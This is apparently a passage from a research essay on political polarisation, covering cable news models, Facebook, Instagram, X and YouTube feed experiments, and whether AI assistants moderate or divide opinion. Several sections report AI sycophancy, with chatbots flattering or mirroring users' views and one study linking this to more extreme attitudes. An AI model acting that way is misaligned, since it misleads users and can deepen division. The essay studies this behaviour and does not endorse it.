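Cable audiences have become more partisan since then. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, which broadly matches Pew surveys, people who voted Republican made up about three-quarters of Fox's audience by 2008. The 2011 study's low figure for cable is therefore probably out of date.

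More recent research has measured television viewing directly rather than relying on people's memories. In *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) found that about one in seven Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Few viewers who shared a channel's politics also watched the other side. But weak partisans, independents and supporters of the opposing party together made up more than half of the channels' audiences. PolitiFact's *How partisan television media fuels persistent echo chambers* describes research by Broockman and David Rothschild, which found that television audiences were more partisan than online ones and stayed that way for longer.

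These results are compatible with Gentzkow's view, in SNS's *Social media and political polarization* (2020), that most Americans don't have highly partisan news diets. Most people can follow a mix of news, or hardly any, while a sizeable minority watches one side for hours every week. That minority could affect politics a great deal if it votes in primaries. About a quarter of Republican primary voters watched more than eight hours of Fox a month.

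### Can persuasion and sorting add up?

Martin and Yurukoglu used their model to test whether these two forces together could polarise the public. They simulated 10,000 viewers with access to Fox, CNN and MSNBC for ten years. Viewers preferred channels close to their own views, and watching a channel moved their views closer to its position. Watching a channel for an hour a week for a year moved a viewer about 5% of the way there.

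Over the ten years, two clusters of opinion formed, one near Fox and the other between CNN and MSNBC. When the researchers removed viewers' preference for like-minded news, no clear clusters formed. More people watched channels they disagreed with, extreme views became rarer, and the public as a whole moved right because Fox was further from the centre than its rivals. In this model, persuasion creates two clusters only if viewers also prefer channels that share their politics.

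Even with sorting, polarisation rose by only about 2.5%, from 0.279 to 0.286, on an index of how far people cluster into opposing groups. On the same index, polarisation in Americans' answers to survey questions on subjects such as taxes and abortion rose by about 0.004 per decade, but the margin of error included no rise.

Martin and Yurukoglu write in one place that cable news can account for all of the actual increase in polarisation among voters, and in another that it can explain about two-thirds. Neither share means much when the increase is so uncertain. Polarisation in the House of Representatives grew more than ten times as fast, so cable's estimated effect on voters is far too small to match the change among politicians. The model also covers only issue polarisation, although the evidence of a rise is stronger for affective polarisation.

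### Older Americans and other countries

Polarisation grew most among the people who use the internet least, which is evidence against the internet being its main cause. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found this in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, where they combined eight measures of polarisation into one index and compared age groups. In *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, they report that over about 20 years the index rose twice as much among people aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39. The older group was half as likely to have seen campaign news online in 2016.

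Gentzkow acknowledges in *Is social media to blame* that the age pattern doesn't rule out an effect. Social media could polarise the young while something else polarises the old, or it could reach older people indirectly through their families and television. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* covers causal studies in which internet and social media use increased polarisation in established democracies. The age pattern is stronger evidence against the internet being the main cause than against it having any effect.

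Cable news fits the age pattern better. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, people over 65 watched about twice as much Fox as people under 35, and also far more CNN and MSNBC. But older and younger Americans differ in many other ways, so this match is only suggestive.

International comparisons also count against explanations that should apply everywhere. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, measured affective polarisation in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades. The United States had the largest increase. Bownds (2022), in *Increases and decreases in affective polarization over the past 40 years*, lists the rest:

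| Smaller increase | Decrease |
|---|---|
| Canada, Denmark, France, New Zealand, Switzerland | Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway, Sweden |

The internet spread through all of these countries, yet affective polarisation fell in half of them. In an earlier version of the study, which covered nine countries, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro thought the pattern fitted causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news, growing racial divisions and changes in who supports each party. In the 12-country version, polarisation rose most where the non-white share of the population grew and where politicians became more polarised.

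Twelve countries are too few to separate the effects of these causes, which may also reinforce one another. Politicians who move apart may create demand for partisan news, and partisan channels may then reward them for moving further apart. Fox News launched in 1996, so it can't explain any rise in polarisation before then.

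## What did social media recommender systems do to polarisation?

Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, can change people's political opinions and their feelings about the other party. But the effects in experiments have been small, and the largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, found no measurable effect on polarisation. All of them lasted three months or less, so they are a poor guide to what many years of social media did to a whole country.

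### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed predicts how likely the user is to react to each post and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Suppose a platform gives one point for a like and ten for a reply, and makes these predictions for every 100 times it shows a post to similar users (all figures invented):

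| Post | Likes | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake recipe | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| An explanation of both sides of the minimum wage debate | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| An attack on the party that opposes a higher minimum wage | 5 | 3 | 35 |

A recommender system that ranks posts by engagement can place a political attack above a recipe that more people like, because the attack draws more replies. Furious replies count as much as friendly ones. This can happen without anyone at the platform wanting hostility, just as users' ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone wanting flattery.

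Ranking could also make feeds more one-sided over time. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a suspected loop in which users engage with posts that match their politics, the system treats this as a sign that they want more, and the next posts match even more closely.

Evidence from X, formerly Twitter, supports parts of this account. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in X's ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than other political posts. Political posts did get more engagement than non-political ones, and about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were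 hostile, so ranking could still spread hostility by showing people more politics.

### Changing feeds during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta and outside academics ran experiments with consenting users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. The academics had the final say over the analysis, took no money from Meta and registered their plans before they had the data, and Meta could not block publication.

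*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, reports an experiment that replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, as one would expect if engagement ranking favours it. Yet the switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

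Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers were to blame. The median American user got about 50% of their Facebook feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 15% from the other side. Only one user in five got more than 75% from their own side. The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, for half of them, pushed posts from like-minded sources down the feed for three months. This changed where the posts came from:

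| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's politics | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Leans the other way | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The altered feeds also contained slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. But none of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were, changed detectably. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

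One explanation is that the change removed very little political content. The average participant with an altered feed saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. About 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook was political, so perhaps three or four of those posts were about politics. Participants were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, and they still heard about politics from friends, television and other websites.

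Other changes to the feeds had equally little effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, researchers cut posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and found no measurable effects, even among people who had previously seen many such posts. A misinformation researcher warns in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that technology companies may use this result to exonerate themselves.

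### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Facebook's ranking was unusual during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the chronological-feed experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*. Around the beginning of November 2020, Meta started making 63 temporary "break glass" changes to limit untrustworthy news about the election, so participants who kept the ranked feed saw less of this news than usual. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the new ranking cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. University College Dublin, where one of them works, says Meta returned to its earlier practice in March 2021.

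The objection is most serious for the finding that chronological feeds contain more untrustworthy content. Suppose a user would see 100 untrustworthy posts in the usual ranked feed, 90 in a chronological feed and 76 in the ranked feed after the emergency changes. These figures are invented, except for the 24% cut from 100 to 76. In an experiment run during the emergency, ranking would appear to reduce the number of untrustworthy posts from 90 to 76, even though at any other time it would increase the number from 90 to 100.

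The objection means that the experiment could have missed some increase in polarisation caused by ranking, because for about half its duration it compared chronological feeds with an unusually restrained ranked feed. Still, the two kinds of feed differed in many other ways, and the experiment found no effect on polarisation. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues ran on the same dates. Both of its groups had ranked feeds, so the comparison between them was fair, but its results also may not apply to Facebook's usual ranking.

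Outsiders can't easily resolve the dispute because Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. The critics point this out in Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's "break glass" measures*.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a more drastic test by paying people to stop using a platform. 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts. A random 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one week. The longer break had no significant effect on affective or issue polarisation among users of either platform.

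In an earlier experiment with 2,897 people, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists found that leaving Facebook for about a month before the 2018 midterms reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook mattered less in 2020 because people get more political news from other sources during a presidential election. The two experiments also asked about different issues.

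Results from other countries don't show a consistent effect either. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) asked about half of 2,246 French users to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election and found essentially no effect on polarisation. Many of those asked to leave may have cheated, since only a little over a third said they had not checked their feeds at all.

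In Bosnia and Herzegovina, researchers ran a similar experiment in 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook became more polarised against other ethnic groups. They may have missed expressions of regret from members of those groups and talked mostly with people from their own group. When Arceneaux and colleagues combined the French, Bosnian and two American experiments, the average effect on polarisation was about zero.

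These experiments measure the effect of Facebook as a whole, not of how it ranks posts. People who leave stop seeing hostile posts, but they also lose news and contact with friends who disagree with them. In both American experiments, people who left knew less about current events.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied recommendations directly by building a website that imitated YouTube and running four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, people watched up to five videos about either gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new one from four recommendations. The balanced version recommended two videos from each side. The slanted version recommended three from the same side as the video that had just finished.

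Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. For example, they lowered the liberal share of the videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points. Opinions shifted significantly in only one of the three experiments, in which some people became more conservative about the minimum wage, by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, which holds that YouTube radicalises people by recommending ever more extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series had no greater effect on their opinions than the constant one. Moderates shifted slightly depending on whether they had watched the liberal or the conservative series, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

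YouTube's own recommendations on these topics did not become more extreme either, and after an extreme video they tended to be slightly more moderate. But Liu and colleagues collected them after YouTube changed its system in 2019, and without any user's viewing history, so earlier or personalised recommendations may have differed.

The average viewing session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube. Liu and colleagues accept that long exposure could have effects they didn't measure. The slanted and balanced lists also differed by only one video in four.

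### Experiments on X

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect when they targeted hostile posts instead of like-minded sources. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. An AI model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. The extension made no changes for three days. For the next week, it pushed flagged posts far down some users' feeds, and for others it added about 11 flagged posts a day that matched the user's own politics. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

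People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error only just exclude zero. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but there was no detectable effect on these emotions in the final survey.

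This experiment shows that hostile posts can increase affective polarisation and that a different ranking can reduce it. It didn't test whether X's own ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

Gauthier and colleagues did test that. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one. About a quarter of these people had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the ranking on as well as off. These are some of the changes, in percentage points, compared with people who kept their usual feed:

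| Share of users who | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All three changes from switching the ranking on were statistically significant, but none of the changes from switching it off were. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

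The ranked feed made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones 3% more likely. It also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. Some people began following conservative activists when the ranking was switched on. Those who already had the ranked feed kept following the same kinds of accounts after it was switched off, so they still saw posts from many of the same sources.

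The shift in opinion seemed to occur among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed much the same, so it could have increased issue polarisation even though affective polarisation didn't change. But the sample was too small to measure the effect on each party reliably.

Elon Musk, who bought X in 2022, may not be solely responsible for its feed favouring conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues describe an earlier audit, by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, which found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content under the previous owners. The audit measured what users saw, so it can't show whether the feed changed anyone's opinions.

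### Why the results differ

The findings on affective polarisation conflict less than they seem to. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook in 2020 reduced it by 0.031 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of zero to 0.062. Research they cite found that affective polarisation in the United States grew by 0.021 standard deviations a year, so their range covers anything from no effect to a reversal of about three years of growth. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.1-degree effect with three years of growth. By the same conversion, their uncertainty range runs from a few months to almost six years. The two studies measured feelings in slightly different ways, but both are compatible with a reduction equal to a year or two of growth.

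The amount of politics on each platform probably matters too. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 32% of what Piccardi's participants saw on X, after the study excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. Reordering a feed can therefore change the political content someone sees much more on X than on Facebook.

Studies also measured different outcomes. On X, the ranked feed changed opinions about current events but not feelings towards the parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that party identities may take longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows.

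Most of the Meta experiments removed something from the feeds of people who had used the platforms for years. If a ranked feed has already led someone to follow partisan accounts, removing the ranking won't undo that, which may be why the chronological feeds had no effect on attitudes. This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen X's chronological feed were older and more educated than other users, and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Removal can also have an effect, since Piccardi's participants reacted about as strongly to losing hostile posts as to gaining them.

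Finally, all these experiments changed only a few people's feeds. Suppose a senator notices that insulting opponents of a higher minimum wage gets more attention than explaining the policy, and starts posting more insults. Followers with chronological feeds will see the insults too, and television viewers may hear about them on the news. An experiment that compares ranked with chronological feeds would miss this effect because the insults reach both groups.

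Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that shutting a platform down for everybody could have different effects from paying some users to leave. The total effect of social media could therefore be much larger than the effects measured in the experiments. But it is unlikely to be large and harmful everywhere, because affective polarisation has fallen in countries such as Germany and Japan.

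## Will AI assistants draw political groups apart or together?

AI assistants could draw political groups together or apart, and nobody has yet measured their effect on polarisation across a whole country. If most people keep using a few assistants with similar politics, opinions will probably move slightly closer together. If each side adopts its own assistant, or one assistant tells each user something different, political groups could stay as far apart as they are now or move further apart.

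Suppose again that the average Democrat wants a minimum wage of $17 and the average Republican wants $10. Suppose also that hearing an assistant's figure moves people a tenth of the way towards it (all figures invented):

| | Democrats hear | Republicans hear | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses similar assistants | $15 | $15 | $6.30 |
| Each side uses its own assistant | $18 | $9 | $7.20 |
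| The assistant repeats each user's view | $17 | $10 | $7.00 |

A biased assistant that both groups use can reduce polarisation while pulling the whole country towards its own side. If it told everyone $20, both groups would move towards a higher wage, but Republicans would move further, so the gap would shrink to $6.30.

### Do shared assistants moderate opinion?

The best-known case that AI assistants could draw political groups together is Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis in the Financial Times, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, and that all four moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions.

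According to Hvylya, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, with users simulated by AI models. Half of the simulated users had a political persona drawn from real Americans' answers. Burn-Murdoch matched personas to chatbots using polling on which assistants each party's supporters prefer.

UnHerd (2026) points out that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion in this test as 80% of the starting opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's answer. The 20% weight was an assumption, and no real person's opinion changed. Under this formula, a hardliner at 1.0 on a scale from −1 to +1 who talks to a chatbot at 0.2 must end up at 0.84. Anyone more extreme than the chatbot will become more moderate, whatever they discuss.

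The analysis shows that the chatbots' answers were more moderate than hardliners' views, but the 20% figure is probably far too high for ordinary use. Burn-Murdoch justified it with research on models instructed to persuade, and Aldahoul and colleagues detected no shift from models without such instructions.

UnHerd also objects that the analysis leaves out sycophancy. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating effect remained when the chatbots knew a user's politics. A chatbot can lean towards a conservative user and still be less extreme than that user. However, a simulated user may not push for agreement as hard as a committed partisan would.

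Another difficulty is how "extreme" is defined. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, argues, after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, some of the moderation moved people away from mainstream Democratic views. The post adds that experts are sometimes wrong, so an assistant that draws everyone towards expert opinion will sometimes spread a mistake.

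The case that AI assistants will draw political groups together is stronger on matters of fact. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. People who post on social media endorse these theories more often than the general public does. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people respond to accurate answers from AI even after accusations of bias. But those accusations also made people less willing to use AI, so they could drive people away from a shared assistant before it can correct any false beliefs.

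### AI as a mediator

AI can bring people closer together when researchers design it to find agreement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election.

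Ranking helps it find compromises. Suppose five people discussing the minimum wage rank the candidate statements "raise it now", "raise it slowly" and "leave it alone". Two people rank "raise it now" first, two rank "leave it alone" first, and all four rank "raise it slowly" second. The fifth person ranks "raise it slowly" first. That statement beats each alternative by three votes to two, although only one person ranks it first.

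The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised set. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), 5,734 participants preferred AI-written statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* puts the preference at 56%, a fairly narrow majority, and reports that disagreement fell after mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones. Tessler and colleagues report similar results from a demographically representative British sample, although opinions converged only on certain topics.

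These participants had agreed to discuss a question with people who might disagree, and they read and responded to a statement written for the whole group. Someone who is alone when they ask ChatGPT about the minimum wage does none of this. The experiments show what AI could do in a citizens' assembly, but they provide little evidence about the effect of everyday assistants.

Other experiments also found benefits that depended on the design. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, an AI tool suggested rephrased messages during divisive political chats, which people could accept, edit or ignore. The conversations improved, and participants became more willing to let opponents express their views. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that polarisation fell after people talked with a chatbot that broke party stereotypes, either by disagreeing with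 them from their own side or by agreeing with them from the other side.

In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own opinion, either with a chatbot or in an essay. The effects varied with the format, and the researchers warn against treating AI dialogue as a "silver bullet".

### How sorting could drive assistants apart

Partisan assistants can develop even if no company sets out to build one. Törnberg and colleagues call the process a "centrifugal alignment spiral":

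1. Democrats and Republicans tend to choose different assistants.
2. Each developer trains its assistant on feedback from its own users.
3. The assistants' political answers move apart.
4. Users notice the difference, and more of them choose the assistant closer to their own views.

The experiment in which Republicans favoured Grok and Democrats favoured Claude supports the first step. Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback can make models diverge by training pairs of identical models on artificial feedback. One copy's feedback came from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's came from an audience with those proportions reversed.

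They took 500 survey questions that strongly divided the parties and had the model produce eight answers to each. Fifty artificial users then judged the answers to each question. An artificial Republican preferred whichever of the available answers was most popular among real Republicans and rejected the least popular one. The researchers trained each copy on these choices using direct preference optimisation, then tested both copies on 160 new questions. They repeated the whole process five times for each of three model families:

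| Model | Questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. The training sometimes affected subjects it hadn't covered. When the researchers removed a whole subject area, such as economic policy, from Qwen's training questions, the copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions in that area. In the other two model families, the political direction of such differences was less consistent.

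Two copies can also drift apart by chance, and the main experiment included no pair trained on the same kind of audience. A smaller test on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model helps fill this gap. The researchers gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole public:

| Share of feedback from the whole public | Different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
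| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With fully pooled feedback, the two audiences had the same politics, so the remaining 3.8% is a rough estimate of the difference due to chance. Most of the original 31.9% therefore came from the audiences' differing politics. But the researchers ran each condition only once, on one very small model.

A company that runs several assistants can easily pool feedback from their users. Rival companies are unlikely to share feedback, but each could give more weight to feedback from supporters of the party that is under-represented among its users. The company would still have to decide which population to match, and a developer that wanted a partisan product would have no reason to adjust the weights.

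### Why 90/10 is a stress test

Törnberg and colleagues chose a 90/10 split to test whether an audience can change a model at all. Real audiences are much more mixed. In a market with only two assistants, a 90/10 split would mean that 90% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats chose the same one, a gap of 80 percentage points. The gaps in the model-choice experiment were 10 and 20 points, which would produce audiences of about 55/45 and 60/40.

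The artificial users were also more uniform than real partisans. If 55% of Republicans gave one answer in the survey and 45% another, every artificial Republican preferred the first. All the training questions were political and highly divisive, whereas most real feedback concerns things like code and emails. Gentler training reduced the disagreement between the copies to 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The 12% to 41% range is therefore not a forecast of how far ChatGPT and Grok will diverge.

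### When would the spiral grow?

Törnberg and colleagues used a simulation to study what happens when choice and training repeat. It has 5,000 users and four assistants, each with a position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Users cluster around −0.4 and +0.4 and never change their minds. The assistants start near zero. In each of 100 rounds, users tend to choose an assistant close to their own position, and each assistant then moves:

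new position = old position + 0.05 × (audience average − old position) − 0.01 × old position

The second term pulls the assistant towards its users' political views. The third represents a developer's efforts to keep the assistant neutral, and pulls it back to the centre.

The assistants separate only if their audiences are further from the centre than they are. In a simpler case with two assistants, half the users are at −0.4 and half at +0.4. If 60% of the right-wing users and 40% of the left-wing users choose the assistant on the right, its audience averages 0.08. An assistant at 0.05 will then move away from the centre to 0.051, and its audience will probably become slightly more right-wing in the next round. An assistant at 0.10 will move towards the centre, to 0.098.

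The 20-point gap between the parties could reflect a strong reaction to a small difference between assistants, which would start a spiral, or a weak reaction to a larger difference, which would not. The model-choice experiment can't distinguish between these, so the simulation produces a spiral under some plausible assumptions but not others. Its standard version assumes a reaction near the strong end of the plausible range.

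In that version, small initial differences between the assistants grew, and the assistants mostly kept their original order from left to right. The separation largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled feedback between the assistants, which confirms that it came from each assistant learning from its own audience. The separation grew when users habitually returned to the same assistant.

The standard version of the simulation assumes that users care only about politics, not about price or quality, and that no company changes course when its product becomes partisan. No experiment has tested the fourth step, in which people notice the differences created by this kind of training and switch assistants because of them. The spiral is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it is happening. Gab and Truth Social built partisan products on purpose, not as a result of this spiral.

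### One assistant with different answers

An assistant that adapts to each user could keep customers from both parties, which would weaken the spiral. Törnberg and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation by training models on a balanced mix of feedback that always stated the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, compared with only 3–4% for Qwen.

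Mistral showed the least separation between copies in the main experiment, and Qwen the most. This may mean that a model can absorb political differences in one way or the other, but with only three models and one run each, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

Personalised answers wouldn't bring the parties closer together. An assistant that only repeated users' opinions would leave the gap the same, but Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. For now, most models adapt a lot to users who state their party, but ChatGPT's memory has only a small average effect.

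### What happened on Reddit after ChatGPT's release?

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) claim to have observed AI's effect on political debate directly. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, they analysed 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and concluded that ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 increased ideological distance but reduced hostility.

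They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those used in Congress. To remove seasonal patterns, they compared the three months before and after the release with the same months a year earlier. Relative to that earlier year, liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 more conservative.

The study's own estimates show where this effect comes from. The table gives each group's average in thousandths of a point, starting from zero in autumn 2021. Higher numbers are more conservative, and ChatGPT came out between the last two columns:

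| Authors | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +4.2 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −2.9 | −2.0 | −2.3 |

The gap between the two groups barely changed when ChatGPT came out. Wang and colleagues report an effect because the groups had moved closer together a year earlier and didn't do so again. They acknowledge that they measured a departure from that earlier pattern rather than an absolute move apart.

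The earlier pattern is probably an artefact of labelling people liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the whole autumn in the first column. Someone with no strong views who happened to write "gun violence" a few times that autumn would be labelled liberal, then go back to their usual wording in winter. Through this effect, known as regression to the mean, the group would appear to become more conservative without anybody changing their mind.

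Two other results fit this explanation. First, the effect was about four times as large among less active authors, whose labels are more likely to be wrong because they are based on only a handful of comments. Wang and colleagues argue that these people relied more on ChatGPT. Second, when the researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they found an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, although a sound method should have found roughly no effect. They treat this result as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation.

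The fall in hostility is more credible, because it did occur in the months after the release. But it was tiny, about 0.004 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.12. The 2022 midterm campaign took place in the months before the release, so hostility may have fallen because the election was over. The researchers ran tests with false release dates for slant but not for hostility.

Wang and colleagues also report that AI-assisted replies tended to echo the posts they answered, which would be a sign of sycophancy. But their detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, even though three of the four periods they studied came before ChatGPT. The study therefore provides little evidence that ChatGPT divided Reddit's users or made them more polite.

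### How assistants differ from television and feeds

Without good direct evidence, research on older media is a useful guide where assistants work in a similar way:

| | Partisan television | Social media feeds | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few national channels | A few platforms carrying posts from millions of people | A few leading developers, plus many products built on their models |
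| What they optimise | Audience | Engagement | Approval from users and raters, and usefulness |
| Who can see the message | Everyone | Posts are often public, but each feed is private | Usually only the user |
| Opposing views | Rare for loyal viewers | 15% of the median Facebook user's feed | Common in balanced answers, but few conversations are political |

The main lesson of cable news, that persuasion is much more likely to polarise people if each side has its own source, applies well to AI assistants. Which party uses which assistant may therefore matter more than how far the average assistant leans. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), Burn-Murdoch compares AI with early broadcasting, when high costs meant that only elites and experts could broadcast. The comparison fits the training of leading models better than the cheaper products built on them.

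Social media feeds, which promote hostile posts, are a weaker guide to the effects of AI assistants, because an assistant answers in private, where the user's political opponents don't see the answer and react to it. An assistant trained to win its user's approval is more likely to flatter the user than to provoke conflict.

The goals of improving dialogue and increasing engagement can conflict when a platform adds AI to its feed. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* that AI summaries raised the quality of users' comments on a simulated platform but reduced engagement. A company that earns its money from engagement would therefore have a reason to remove the summaries.

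Slant is also harder to expose in a private answer than in a broadcast, but Grok's replies on X are public. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that people often ask Grok to settle heated public arguments, such as those over which candidate to support in Nigeria.

*Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check claims on X between February and September 2025. Republicans leaned towards Grok and Democrats towards Perplexity, but the two sides weren't necessarily getting different facts. On 188 posts, Grok's verdicts matched a professional fact-checker's 58% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59%).

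Public answers may not create much common ground either, since other research cited there found that Grok's replies often reach few people. Preliminary work described by He and colleagues links the arrival of these chatbots to lower use of Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. If the chatbots caused this drop, people may be replacing corrections attached to posts with ones they request themselves.

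Assistants also have fewer chances to influence political opinions than a news channel or a busy feed. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Users mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents, and few stated an opinion. The rarity of political conversations should slow both convergence and polarisation, just as it limited the covert campaign run by Velez and colleagues. The collections don't represent all users, because they come from people who agreed to share their chats, used a public testing site or posted links to their conversations.

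Major events can make conversations with AI assistants more partisan. Zu compared chats just before and after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election. After the call, Americans discussing politics expressed more opinions, used more emotional language and took more extreme positions, though they didn't bring up politics much more often. Conversations in other countries showed no comparable change. An assistant that mirrors its user would probably do the most harm at times like this.

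The small effects in feed experiments are a poor guide to the size of an assistant's effect. People scroll past most posts, but they ask an assistant questions and read the replies, so a single conversation can have more influence than a single post, even if political conversations are rare. A similar experiment with assistants would also miss the spiral that Törnberg and colleagues describe, because a developer wouldn't retrain its model in response to a few thousand users.
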